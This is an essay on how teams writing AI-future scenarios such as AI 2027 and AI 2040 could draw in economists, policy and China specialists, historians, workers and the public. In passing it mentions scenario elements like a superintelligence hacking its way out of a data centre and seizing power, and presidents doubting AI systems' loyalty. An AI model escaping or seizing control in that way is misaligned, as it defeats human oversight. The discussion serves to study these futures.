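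Labour economists know what happens to people who lose their jobs. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme case, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. Pay for office and professional work is 11.5% lower than it would have been without AI, while pay in all other occupations is 34% higher. An author could use these figures to write a plausible political conflict between accountants and electricians. But in the model, an accountant who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage. A labour economist would know how much less displaced workers earn in practice, and for how long.

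Specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition and profits, could assess whether one AI company is likely to stay ahead and whether customers or shareholders would get most of the gains. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies to be the biggest single winners. It also wants them to publish their research methods, and accepts that this would cut their profits sharply. These specialists could also assess whether investors would still pay for new models in that case.

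Public finance economists study taxes and government spending. If the share of income that goes to workers falls from 60% to 45%, as in the extreme case, a government that relies on taxing wages has a problem. *Simulating the Global Effect of Transformative AI* (2024) describes a model of the world economy that tracks government budgets and the distribution of income across regions and generations. The model would suit a scenario set in more than one country.

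Such a specialist would have had plenty to check in *AI 2040*. According to Astral Codex Ten, the government in the scenario pays every American $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for extreme falls in prices. The payment rises 64-fold in two years, while an economy growing at 80% a year grows about 3.2-fold. *AI 2040* ties the payment to computing power, which becomes plentiful much faster than most things, so the two growth figures may be compatible. But readers will want to know how many houses or hospital visits $1.6 million buys.

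Someone who works on measuring prices could help here too. The economist Philip Trammell argues that once robots can copy themselves, prosperity could explode without GDP exploding, or the other way round. A scenario should therefore describe what people can afford as well as how fast GDP grows.

Economists should not decide alone how the government in a scenario responds. In the survey, 14% of economists supported guaranteeing a job to everyone who wants one, compared with 57% of the public. An elected president facing mass unemployment may care more about what the public supports.

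At the $100 an hour that Karger and colleagues paid experts, a scenario team could hire two economists for a full day each for only about $1,600. It should choose two who expect AI to affect the economy differently, give both the same list of what AI can do in each year of the draft, and ask them to write separately about what happens to jobs, prices and profits. Where their accounts differ, the team can ask each economist what evidence would change their mind.

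## Recruiting people who know government, politics and other countries

Economists can estimate how many people will lose their jobs to AI, but a scenario also has to describe how voters, officials and foreign governments respond. The *AI 2027* team relied mainly on its reviewers from Washington think tanks and Congress for this, and on Larsen's experience in AI policy.

Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that the team first thought it would have to predict the 2024 presidential election, then realised it would publish after the vote. Its "best guess" for 2028 was Vance. An early draft had California's SB 1047 becoming law. The bill would have required AI companies to write a safety and security plan before spending $100 million on training a model, according to Center for AI Policy's *Presidential Candidates Disappointingly Quiet on AI*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The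 published scenario has no meaningful regulation of AI, which Kokotajlo described as "reading the tea leaves".

He defended these guesses by saying that nobody in Washington knew what would happen either. That is fair for elections, since no specialist could have said in early 2025 who would win in 2028. But political specialists also know how procedures work and which events tend to lead to others. A former aide in Sacramento might not have predicted the veto, but would have told the team to plan for one.

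Few people in January 2020 expected President Trump to approve generous unemployment benefits. Mowshowitz did not either, but he thinks anyone who foresaw months of pandemic lockdowns could have predicted it. Someone who has drafted emergency legislation could make this kind of prediction for an AI scenario by taking the crisis as given and saying which bills would become easy to pass.

Kokotajlo also told Lawfare that AI becomes so important in *AI 2027* that "everything else just sort of gets steamrolled by it". That may justify giving politics little detail late in the story, but it is a weaker reason to do so in the months before, when governments can still change the outcome.

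### The forecasts and the 2026 elections

Several states have passed the kind of law that *AI 2027* did not predict. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that California's SB 53 has required large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days since January 2026. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) says Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028. If these laws count as meaningful, the forecast was wrong, but the error does little to weaken the scenario because a company can publish its framework, report incidents and pass its audits while still racing.

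The midterm elections matter more. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *AI 2027*, Congress does not step in partly because it defers to the president, and a Congress run by the other party is unlikely to defer. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. But Trump can veto its bills, and it may still be slow and poorly informed, the other reasons given in the scenario. The claim that Congress does not stop the leading company is now less certain, and a committee staffer could say which powers the new majority is likely to use first.

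*AI 2040* appeared four months before the midterms. In its story, Congress passes an AI Transparency Act in 2027 that changes little, and AI is the biggest topic of the 2028 presidential race, according to the trade site SmarterX. The forecast about the 2028 race looks bold after the midterms. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. An election analyst could tell the authors what would have to happen by 2028 for AI to matter more to voters than prices or immigration.

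### Rivalry abroad and conflict at home

The most developed political criticism of *AI 2040* comes from Richard Ngo, an AI researcher whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise its drafts. His essay, "Selective Optimism", calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and objects that readers cannot distinguish what the authors want from what they expect. For example, readers cannot tell whether humanity hands control to AI systems in 2040 because that is the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or the easiest to sell. Mowshowitz reports that Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the aspirational parts from the realistic ones.

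Ngo also thinks the authors pay too much attention to China and too little to domestic politics. He expects AI to cause serious disruption inside both the United States and China well before superintelligence. Republicans remember social media companies removing posts and fear that AI companies will do something similar. Democrats fear the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. China's leaders worry about keeping control of their population. If leaders in both countries fear upheaval at home more than they fear each other, they may slow down without a treaty, or at least have domestic rules in place before they negotiate one. Ngo thinks a treaty built on such rules would be sturdier, and that a deal made from the top down could help a president to concentrate power.

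His historical evidence is the cold war, when the United States was divided over civil rights and the Vietnam War and raced hard against the Soviet Union, mainly in space. Vietnam is an awkward example because America was fighting there partly to contain communism, so foreign rivalry helped cause the domestic conflict as well as competing with it. A historian of the period could say how often presidents gave up an advantage over Moscow because of trouble at home.

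Ngo also worries that assuming a race can help to cause one. He compares the authors to the mathematician John von Neumann, whose logic led him to favour the United States attacking the Soviet Union first, although the two countries avoided nuclear war. AI companies have promoted the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought the day after attending Trump's inauguration. In it, he told the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

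Larsen answers that people in Washington already think and talk this way, so a scenario has to acknowledge it. Mowshowitz dislikes the race framing but agrees, and he expects most readers to dismiss a story without it. Another critic Mowshowitz quotes has the opposite complaint, that *AI 2040* underestimates American hostility to China.

Larsen and Ngo can both be right. Officials may believe in the race partly because companies told them about it, and one more scenario that takes it for granted could strengthen that belief, though it is hard to say by how much. A recent White House or Pentagon official would at least know whether colleagues wanted to beat China for its own sake or used China as an argument for things they wanted anyway. In the second case, a domestic crisis could change their minds quickly. Kokotajlo has accepted part of the criticism, since he now thinks serious domestic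 regulation would realistically come before a deal.

### Could the government take over the companies?

In *AI 2040*, presidential candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI while many voters dislike AI companies. A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement of the scenario asked why no candidate simply promises to take the companies over. The reader argued that politicians competing for attention favour simple solutions, and that the United States, which once banned alcohol, is capable of drastic ones. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands while negotiating over it with China.

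*AI 2040* does include a kind of government takeover. In Plan B, the branch in which America tries to stop China by sabotage, the president brings American AI development into a single national project. But that project is directed against China. The reader was describing a takeover that voters demand because they distrust the companies, which could happen without any conflict with China.

The reader believed that the Defense Production Act already gives the government the authority. A lawyer would be more cautious, because the act lets a president make companies put defence orders first, which is a much weaker power than taking ownership of them. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. Money is another obstacle, since buying Anthropic alone would cost about $1 trillion at its recent valuation.

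*What AI nationalization could really look like* calls an outright takeover highly unlikely without an extraordinary crisis. It quotes Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, as saying that nationalisation comes in degrees. The government could review models before release, attach conditions to what it buys, or tie companies to national security contracts. An author who considered only private ownership and full seizure would miss these more likely steps.

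In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a similar complaint about the main plan, in which an alarmed president quickly compels the companies to cooperate, reorganises their computing power and commits the country to a ten-year international regime. Friedman replies that "an election mandate is not an administrative apparatus". Private companies own the data centres, Congress controls the money, courts hear property claims, and states influence energy and construction. A formal treaty needs the Senate's consent.

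The authors can answer that they deliberately assumed America makes only good choices. This covers a president's decision to seek a deal, and perhaps even senators' decision to support it. But carrying out good choices still requires laws, court rulings and planning permission, which take time. If they take three years and superintelligence is two years away, the plan fails even though everyone chose well.

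### What Beijing would accept

The authors allowed themselves to assume that America would act wisely, but they wanted China to behave believably. Astral Codex Ten gives their reasons for thinking China would agree to a deal. Chinese leaders would share American fears about the speed of change and the risk of extinction. They would also be losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit them.

Yishan, one of the critics Mowshowitz quotes, argues that China might accept equality with America in AI but would reject any deal that kept America ahead. Mowshowitz thinks that if this is true, there is probably no deal both sides would sign, although desperate times could change that. He also notes that peace agreements often contain concessions that looked impossible until the day of signing.

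Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a tie. In Plan A, both countries let their AI systems become more capable at the same time and rate. Someone in Beijing might still see American superiority in a deal that left the United States with more chips or better companies. A specialist who has studied how China negotiated over trade or nuclear weapons could say which of these China's leaders would insist on changing. Mowshowitz does not introduce any of the critics in this exchange as a China specialist, and he writes that the discussion "could use more Chinese perspectives".

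China's domestic politics are just as uncertain. Ngo expects China's leaders to be cautious because they value stability, although he accepts that AI could help them with surveillance and censorship. Friedman complains that *AI 2040* ignores the chance that AI will concentrate more power in the party-state. If AI does, the leaders have a reason to speed up its development that is unrelated to America, and a promise of equality would not remove that reason.

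In *AI 2027*, the Chinese government often seems to reason as the American government does. Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, quotes a passage in which the American president begins to worry about the AI systems' loyalty and then "China comes to many of the same conclusions". China might do so, but a China specialist would ask who in the government would reach those conclusions, and whether anyone would dare to give the leader bad news about a project he had backed. Depending on the answers, China could respond months later than it does in the scenario, which is a long delay when takeoff lasts a year.

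A team should look for at least two China specialists, because the subject is too large for one. A person who reads party documents may know little about chip factories, and someone who has worked at a Chinese AI company may never have dealt with diplomats. It also helps if the specialists disagree about whether the United States and China are in an existential struggle, since the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* says the answer to its title question depends on that.

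Other countries get even less attention. Astral Codex Ten says Plan A eventually brings them in as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", and that including them is not strictly necessary. It calls control of the chip supply easy because the important factories are in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Taiwan is one of those places, and the plan would have Taiwan's most valuable company accept Chinese auditors. A specialist on Taiwan might think a government there would rather risk a quarrel with Washington than agree to this.

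### A European set of scenarios

American authors wrote both of the scenarios discussed so far. CFG, the Centre for Future Generations, wrote its scenarios for policymakers, with Europe's position among its concerns. CFG's *The future of AI* has five, each with two endings:

- Plateau: AI progress stalls and useful, narrow products spread.
- Big AI: a few companies control capable AI agents.
- Diplomacy: a major accident in 2028 slows development sharply.
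- Arms Race: the American and Chinese governments compete through large national projects.
- Takeoff: AI automates AI research and progress accelerates.

European governments have their own motives in these stories. In one ending of Plateau, an American company releases a powerful model that anyone can download, and European governments refuse to restrict such models. They use them in public services because they can keep sensitive data under their own control and need the savings as their populations age. Researchers then break the model's safeguards, and hackers use the unrestricted versions that follow to attack companies and town halls. An author who knew Europe only for its AI regulation might have written that the EU banned the model immediately.

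In the scenario, the EU responds to the attacks by turning its cybersecurity agency into a supranational police force with emergency powers. A lawyer is needed to judge whether this is plausible, because member states guard their control over policing and national security. If they had to amend the EU treaties first, the force would not exist until years after the attacks.

CFG consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government. It excluded people with direct ties to industry so that commercial interests would not influence the results. The experts received a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in November, and some sent comments as late as April 2025. CFG also asked specialists separate questions about their own fields, such as AI development in China.

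In the first version of Arms Race, competition between governments led to open conflict. Reviewers suggested that countries might act more cautiously and remain divided for a long time without fighting, so CFG wrote both endings. The comments also led CFG to say more about how AI would affect the major economies. CFG later added an ending to Takeoff in which developers are spread across more of the world, but this was a response to strong models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, not to the reviewers' comments.

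CFG identifies only one person on its list of experts, Slavina Ancheva, as having worked for an EU institution. Kokotajlo and Lifland are also on the list, so the European scenarios are not fully independent of *AI 2027*. CFG thanks Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, for contributing several experts, but none of the 18 experts it names has that affiliation. Readers, including teams that would like to consult the same people, therefore cannot tell who advised on China.

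### Testing a policy by writing it out

Policy specialists have good reason to write scenarios themselves, because scenarios can test policies. In the AI Futures Project's test, "scenario scrutiny", a policy passes if someone can write a plausible story in which it makes the world better. The project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* says that some proposals look great at first, but that when someone traces their effects, it becomes hard to tell whether they would help at all.

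In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project explains that a plan is weaker if it works only when a major actor goes against its own incentives. One reader objected that this makes little sense for a president who changes tariffs on a whim. The project answered that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour if its author can argue that the person will probably be irrational in the required way. Someone who has worked for that president is well placed to make that argument.

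A second reader pointed out that every scenario also implies who has the authority to decide and who can overrule them. Many policies fail because nobody has the power that the scenario gives them. AI researchers most need help with this, since they can describe a data centre inspection in detail without knowing which agency would send the inspectors.

To see how the test works on the proposed takeover, suppose Congress votes in March 2029 to buy the leading AI company because voters distrust its managers.

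1. The president appoints the new managers. He now controls the most capable AI in the country, so people who feared the old chief executive have a new person to fear.
2. Some of the best researchers leave for a rival, which catches up by the autumn.
3. China's leaders see a civilian company become a state project and increase their own spending.
4. In 2030, tests suggest that the next model is unsafe. The president has told voters that public ownership would keep America in front, and pausing would look like failure.

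None of these steps is certain, but each is in somebody's interest. The author has to improve the policy, and could, for example, have an independent board appoint the managers and the law cover every leading company at once. The fourth step is the hardest to fix. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), which analyses an American government project of this kind, lists the ability to turn away from rapid development among its highest priorities. A budget specialist might suggest releasing the money in stages, so that Congress has to vote again before the project trains a larger model.

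A specialist who only comments on someone else's draft might notice the second step but miss the fourth, which appears only after a year has passed in the story. Writing the story also takes less work than drafting a bill.

### Whom to ask, and about what

"Policy expert" is too broad a description for recruiting. The table gives one load-bearing claim for each kind of specialist.

| Specialist | Claim | What the specialist could correct |
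|---|---|---|
| Serving or former official | The American and Chinese leaders settle limits on AI by telephone (*AI 2040*) | Who has to agree beforehand, and how long that takes |
| Legislative staff | Congress does not stop the leading company (*AI 2027*) | What a hostile majority can do without the president's signature |
| Election analyst | The 2028 election produces a president who can make the deal (*AI 2040*) | Which candidates could win and still keep their party's support |
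| Country specialist | China accepts the deal (*AI 2040*) | What its leaders would regard as equality |
| Lawyer | The president can quickly compel the companies (*AI 2040*) | Which steps need a new law, compensation or the Senate |
| Historian | The deal lasts for ten years (*AI 2040*) | How long similar agreements survived, and what ended them |

The election analyst's question is harder than it looks. A reader of Astral Codex Ten recalled the saying that "only Nixon could have opened relations with China", because his record protected him from accusations of weakness, and concluded that the president who signs Plan A would have to come from the right. If so, the scenario needs a Republican who wins in 2028, wants a deal and can hold the party together, and there may be no such person.

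Serving officials know the most about current policy but can say little in public. Former officials can speak more freely, though their knowledge goes out of date. A person who left the White House before ChatGPT came out can explain how a president receives bad news, but not which of today's advisers understands AI. A team should also recruit both Democrats and Republicans, since they know their own party's voters and donors better.

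### Using history

Historians can help with AI scenarios, though they are easy to overlook because nothing like superintelligence has happened before. *AI 2040* already relies on history to estimate how long a deal could last. Astral Codex Ten mentions two precedents. The START and New START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, until Russia's war in Ukraine undermined them, and New START expired in 2026. The nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

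Plan A needs an agreement closer to START. It estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach a decisive advantage. If the deal collapsed after two years, most of the time it was meant to provide would be lost. A historian could say whether an AI treaty would be more like START or the Iran deal. The Iran deal was a political commitment that the next American president could abandon, which suggests that Friedman's point about the Senate applies to how long an AI treaty would last as well as how soon it would start.

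In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) warns against applying one precedent to every kind of AI. Controls like those on nuclear technology may suit AI that is dangerous, expensive and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. Dangerous AI that many people can afford is more like genetic engineering. Plan A begins with the first kind of AI, but improvements in chips and algorithms could lead to the second, so its authors may need a historian of biotechnology for the later chapters.

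History can also challenge ideas that come out of games, such as the lie detector from the *AI 2027* exercises. Issues in Science and Technology's *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make* includes polygraph testing among its precedents for managing AI. American agencies screened employees with polygraphs for decades although scientists doubted that the machines worked. A president might therefore start testing for loyalty as soon as an AI lie detector is on sale, long before a reliable one exists.

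RAND, an American research organisation, and the Long Run Institute tried to bring history into scenario work more systematically. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-day workshop in Washington in June 2024. Its 12 participants included business leaders, technologists, executive branch staff and two former members of Congress, one from each party.

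They used backcasting, which means starting from a desirable future and working out how society could have reached it. The organisers gave them two versions of 2045, one in which AI supports local production and direct democracy, and one in which people with AI-enhanced abilities live in harmony with people who have none. The participants had to explain what happened between 2025 and 2030, what followed, and which surprises helped or got in the way.

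Kokotajlo writes forwards to avoid bending events towards a chosen ending, and backcasting invites that mistake. As a check, workshop participants read three case studies from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, about machines that replaced workers, the spread of electricity, and monopolies. The first covered a period when the British economy grew but real wages hardly did. Its readers will want to know why Americans in *AI 2040* receive $25,000 each within a few years of AI taking their jobs, when British workers waited decades for a share of the gains.

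Lempert and colleagues believe the case studies widened the participants' imagination and made the discussion more realistic. This is the organisers' impression, since no second group did the exercise without the case studies. The policy ideas were fairly general, such as more flexible regulation and more international cooperation. Most participants already had some connection to RAND or the institute, and the organisers recommend inviting a wider range of people next time and letting them write the futures themselves.

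## Recruiting workers and members of the public

Workers and members of the public can contribute knowledge of their own jobs and households to a scenario. Economists can estimate how many paralegals are likely to lose their jobs to AI, but they would need a paralegal to tell them what she does all day and what her family would do if her pay stopped. Workers and members of the public also arguably have a claim to help decide which futures get discussed, even if they predict them no better than anyone else, because AI will change their lives whether or not they write about it.

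A team that wants to know how an insurance office works needs only one good claims handler, and can judge her contribution by whether she corrects the draft. But if the team accepts that workers and the public should have a say, it needs people from many walks of life and has to let them influence more than the details.

### The criticism of *AI 2027*

Soon after *AI 2027* appeared, Saffron Huang, who studies AI's effects on society at Anthropic, wrote that trying to predict AI outcomes accurately is "highly counterproductive for good outcomes". She thought the authors' emphasis on their credentials would make the story seem inevitable, especially to people who had thought little about AI. *AI 2027* did say that its authors hoped the scenario would not happen, but only in a footnote inside an information box. Jessica Dai discussed the criticism with Huang in *The Future is Constructed, Not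 Predicted*, a podcast episode for the online publication Reboot.

Dai and Huang argue that forecasters are part of the world they describe, so a prediction can change what people do. Dai mentions the theory that 2016 forecasts favoured Hillary Clinton so strongly that some of her supporters stayed at home, though she admits that nobody can show this. A friend of Huang's who works on AI safety found *AI 2027* depressing. Discouraging readers does harm if they could still change the outcome.

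They also think the story leaves out most of the people who make decisions. Businesses in it adopt AI almost automatically, whereas real managers do not replace their staff as soon as research shows that AI has reached a certain level. Huang says, admitting that she exaggerates, that the public behaves like a single mass. She also finds it bleak that two unnamed committee members decide whether humanity survives. She and Dai wish the story had marked the points where somebody could have chosen differently and let readers explore what followed. Players in the tabletop exercises could do this because they saw the results of their own actions.

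Dai suggests that more people should do the research and make their own forecasts, but neither she nor Huang says that members of the public should have helped to write *AI 2027*. Dai's suggestion can be extended into an argument for including them. If a famous scenario affects what people think is possible, choosing its events is a form of power, and a few people with similar jobs currently hold it. Huang herself works at an AI company, and a lorry driver would probably mark different decision points from hers.

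Even the milestones depend on who chooses them. Huang describes a popular Metaculus question about whether AI will match humans by 2040. To count, an AI must match three graduate students from leading universities on exam questions in physics, mathematics and computer science. She asks why this should be the standard for human intelligence. People who care for the elderly might choose a different test, and AI would probably pass it in a different year.

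Ben Recht, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, objects to forecasts more generally. According to jasmi.news's summary of his view, scenarios and expert surveys mix evidence with advocacy because the people who frame them are always trying to advance their own goals. The *AI 2027* team says in a footnote to its scenario that some people mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy, but adds, "We emphatically are not doing this" (quoted in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a discussion on LessWrong).

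That answers a charge of deliberate advocacy, but authors can also favour their own concerns without noticing. Huang observes that the forces driving the story are the ones AI safety researchers already worried about. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion argues that Kokotajlo's leaving OpenAI over safety shows that he seriously disagreed with the company, but not that he gave up its other assumptions. Recht's point would apply equally to a trade union's scenario, because a union would have its own goals. Adding more groups therefore would not make scenarios neutral, but readers could compare them and see which events only one group includes.

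### How Kokotajlo and Sun reply

By Huang's account, Kokotajlo told her online that he did not want to create a self-fulfilling prophecy but doubted that his team had that much influence. Huang thinks he underrates his influence. Kokotajlo also told her that recommendations would come later, and would make more sense once people understood where AI was heading by default. He said that there are "no adults in the room", so a broad public conversation is better than relying on a handful of powerful people.

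He took the danger more seriously when he spoke to jasmi.news. AI companies might use *AI 2027* to raise money, or cite China and careless rivals as reasons to cut corners on safety. He said this kept him up at night "a bit", but he expects they would find another excuse without it. He compared keeping quiet to knowing that a bus is heading for a cliff and saying nothing in case the driver accelerates.

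Sun doubts many of the predictions in *AI 2027* but likes the format. She thinks publishing dated predictions takes courage, because people will mock the authors for every mistake, and that courage persuades her that the authors believe what they wrote. Plenty of people already write policy reports, and she wants new styles that make readers consider a wider range of outcomes. She also hoped to hold a half-day writing workshop in San Francisco for people from different backgrounds. Participants would need only basic familiarity with AI and could write about just one subject, such as jobs.

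Kokotajlo's reply treats the public mainly as readers. In his analogy, the passengers should hear about the cliff, but they have no part in choosing the route. This may be enough for a forecast, since whether China steals an American model does not depend on what readers would like. But *AI 2040* recommends what America should do, and robots do almost all the physical work in it. Forecasters have no special authority on whether people would want to live that way, so Dai and Huang's argument is much stronger against *AI 2040* than against *AI 2027*.

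### Who takes part in scenario research

Computing researchers have been bringing non-experts into scenario work for years. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2025) searched a large library of computing papers from January 2015 to January 2025, screened 555 records, and kept 59 studies that used scenarios to explore the future of a new technology. AI was the main subject of 21 studies, and all but one of those 21 were from 2022 or later.

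In three of the 59 studies, the researchers wrote and judged the scenarios alone. The table sorts the other 56 by how much influence participants had.

| Level | What participants could do | Studies | Experts wrote | Both wrote | Non-experts wrote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consult | Rate or comment on scenarios | 21 | 19 | 2 | 0 |
| Include | Change what the researchers had drafted | 13 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
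| Collaborate | Help create scenarios, with less authority than the researchers | 17 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Own | Design the process and decide the outcome | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Language models wrote the scenarios in the two remaining "include" studies. Altogether, experts alone wrote the scenarios in 27 studies, and non-experts alone wrote them in 12. Barnett and colleagues count anyone with a professional background in the technology or its field of use as an expert, so a nurse assessing hospital software could be one.

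The studies suggest that almost anybody can take part if the method suits them. Journalists played a Dungeons & Dragons-style game about tools for detecting faked videos. Members of the ovaHimba, an Indigenous people in Namibia and Angola, walked through their community together and discussed which technologies would help them. Other researchers made storyboards without text for people in Morocco who could not read, and spoken scenarios for people with little or no sight.

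One of the "include" studies would be easy to adapt for AI scenarios. Researchers gave social housing tenants a possible future for smart home devices. The tenants changed it, then imagined how it would work where they lived. A scenario team could keep its own claims about what AI can do in 2029 and ask tenants to rewrite everything that happens in their building.

In 19 of the 59 studies, researchers wrote the scenarios themselves after watching or listening to participants. This helps people who dislike writing, but the researcher then decides which remarks matter. Using a language model to write scenarios raises a similar problem. Julia Barnett, Kimon Kieslich and Nicholas Diakopoulos used one to write many scenarios about the effects of a rule in the EU's AI Act. They later used these scenarios to make the harms concrete for members of the public, who then suggested policies. The scenarios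 gave participants a starting point, but the model had already determined most of the harms they saw.

Barnett and colleagues counted who took part and why, but did not test whether participation made predictions more accurate. The main aim was to learn what people needed or valued in 22 studies, and to anticipate threats in only ten. Most of the studies concerned a single technology, such as voice assistants, rather than the future of a whole country. The studies are good evidence that non-experts can express what they want from a technology, but provide little evidence on whether non-experts would have improved the causes and dates in *AI 2027*.

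### AI builders and worker representatives in Washington

In 2026, organisers reported on two workshops that dealt with AI's effects on society more broadly. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings companies and civil society groups together, held one with the Windfall Trust in Washington on July 29 and 30. The 46 participants considered two versions of 2030, according to Partnership on AI's *Planning for More Than One Future*. In the "Slow" future, AI keeps improving but disruption is gradual, and people work fewer hours than they want or have unstable earnings. In the "Fast" future, jobs disappear faster than new ones appear.

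About a third of the participants came from industry, including leading AI companies. Most of the others came from unions and civil society organisations, and a few from international institutions. The participants added to and revised a list of policies in small groups, then voted for the most promising. Some groups discussed the United States and others the rest of the world.

Their disagreements would be more useful to a scenario author than the list of popular policies. Some groups wanted unemployment insurance to expand automatically once job losses reached a set level. Others replied that governments have historically built such protections only after a crisis. In a scenario where AI destroys millions of jobs within a year, the timing of these protections determines whether people receive help before or after they fall behind on rent. Participants in the American discussions also favoured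 expanding Medicare and Social Security, because a fast transition might leave no time to set up new programmes. An author could use that reasoning to choose which agency sends out the first payments.

People from different countries also disagreed about training. The American groups generally made it a priority in both futures. In the global discussions, participants were more likely to think training mattered mainly if change was slow, and preferred public investment and social protection if it was fast. They were also wary of paying for these measures with loans to countries already deep in debt. An author who knew only the American debate might assume that displaced workers everywhere should be retrained.

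Many participants feared that their proposals were too small for the Fast future. Partnership on AI treats this fear as a finding, and it is a reason to doubt scenarios in which one new law solves mass unemployment.

The workshop gave participants a say over policies but much less over the futures. The organisers had prepared the two futures beforehand, with advice from a steering committee and drawing partly on the OECD's work on how AI's abilities might develop. Participants could not decide that a third future mattered more. They were also leaders of organisations. A union leader knows whether members would strike and what an employer might offer to prevent it, but may not have done the members' job for twenty years.

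### Volunteers and science-fiction writers in Berlin

The Berlin workshop started with individual volunteers. SCRIPTS, a research centre that studies the global political order, organised it with a science-fiction bookshop. SCRIPTS's *Contested Futures* (2026) mentions three of the volunteers: a doctoral student, the leader of AI work at a Bavarian firm, and a retired IT worker whose first programs were in binary. At least two of the three know far more about computers than most Berliners.

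Participants worked in groups of five, each with a coach who writes or studies science fiction. The organisers told one group to imagine a dystopia, one a utopia and one something in between, so the results do not show which future anyone expected. The workshop lasted three hours, including one hour for building the scenario.

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist, coached the utopian group. In *On the Possibility of Imagining Utopias* (Hermann, 2026), she recalls that she was sceptical. In earlier workshops, positive visions had often been clichés about flying cars, or had assumed that people make the right decisions once they have enough information. This group first listed what it wanted from AI, including fairer healthcare, help dealing with public offices, and a ban on business models whose algorithms divide society. It then sketched a day in the life of a teenager called Kai, for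 whom AI stays mostly in the background.

One participant was deeply moved and said he had never thought so positively about the future. He concluded that people can make real anything they can imagine. His hope addresses Huang's complaint about discouraged readers, but his conclusion does not follow. Kai's day skips the years leading up to it, which is the weakness Kokotajlo saw in the 2021 workshop stories. A critic cannot say which step is wrong until somebody writes down who passed the ban on divisive algorithms, in what year, and how the companies responded.

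Each coach then wrote their own story. Theresa Hannig described Berlin in 2036 under an incompetent far-right government, preparing for Olympic Games it cannot afford. Jens Lubbadeh wrote about two teenagers whose experience of AI depends on which side of the city they grew up on. Lubbadeh's idea would improve many AI scenarios, because they tend to assume that everyone in a country has the same access to AI. But readers cannot tell how much of the idea came from his group.

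### What to ask them

Volunteers for an AI workshop are likely to be unusually interested in AI, and probably have time to spare. A team can reduce this problem by paying participants and recruiting from the trades and towns its story affects. It should also tell them what AI can do in each year of the draft, because most do not follow the field. Members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expect AI to matter less by 2040 than experts do. Their average rating on the Technological Richter Scale was 7.25 in 2026, about 0.8 below the experts', and had risen by only 0.07 since the first survey. Nobody knows yet who is right, but experts have repeatedly underestimated AI, so a team has little reason to prefer the lower number.

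Suppose a draft scenario has AI replacing most claims handlers at American insurers in 2029. The team could give a claims handler a list of what AI can do that year and ask her to go through a normal workday, task by task. She might say that AI could write every letter, but that she spends her afternoons persuading garages to send the right paperwork. Economists need this kind of detail to work out which tasks will still need people. Her prediction of whether AI will be able to persuade the garages by 2031 would be less reliable.

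Questions about households work better when they are about past events. Few people know what they would do if their whole profession disappeared, but someone who lived through a factory closure can say what her family stopped buying first, how long they waited before moving, and whom they blamed. One account gives an author a believable sequence of events, but the team needs a survey or a labour economist to find out how common that sequence is.

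Ordinary people can also affect the central plot. In *AI 2027*, most Americans favour talks with China, but the president ignores them. A union organiser or a campaigner could suggest what those voters would do next, and people who have fought a data centre in their town could say how long they delayed it. None of them is likely to know how fast AI research will speed up, what goals an AI system will have, or what Beijing would accept. The team would therefore learn very little about AI by having a workshop vote on when superintelligence will arrive, though it would learn what the participants think.

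To respect people's claim to a say, a team has to consult them before it writes a draft. It could ask 30 people in different jobs what they would need a story about the next ten years to tell them. They might want to know whether they could keep their homes, or whether a person could overrule an AI that refused them a benefit. The core team usually keeps control of the final text, but if it publishes these questions next to the scenario, readers can see which ones the scenario leaves unanswered.

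## Ways to bring in new writers: contests, workshops, games and interviews

A team that wants a former official's help could ask them to write a whole scenario, play the president in a game for an afternoon, or give an hour-long interview. Contests require the most effort from contributors, and they have worked badly for scenarios so far.

### Contests

After publishing *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for any high-quality alternative scenario. It named three existing pieces that would have qualified, including *A History of the Future* by Rudolf Laine. About 15 people entered, and Kokotajlo told jasmi.news that most entries were very poor.

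He marked them down mainly for being implausible. In one, life stays normal until a superintelligence suddenly hacks its way out of a data centre and takes over. In another, the Pope gives a speech and the world moves peacefully to global government. Other entries skipped large parts of the timeline or left important questions unanswered. Laine's piece is the kind of scenario Kokotajlo wants. It starts in the present and moves forward in periods, covering for each one politics, ordinary life, what AI can do, why it has improved and whether it is aligned.

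In both the takeover and the Pope's speech, the author left out the steps in between. An editor could have asked which government gave up power first and what it got in return. Contest judges usually see an entry only after it is finished, when it is too late to ask such questions.

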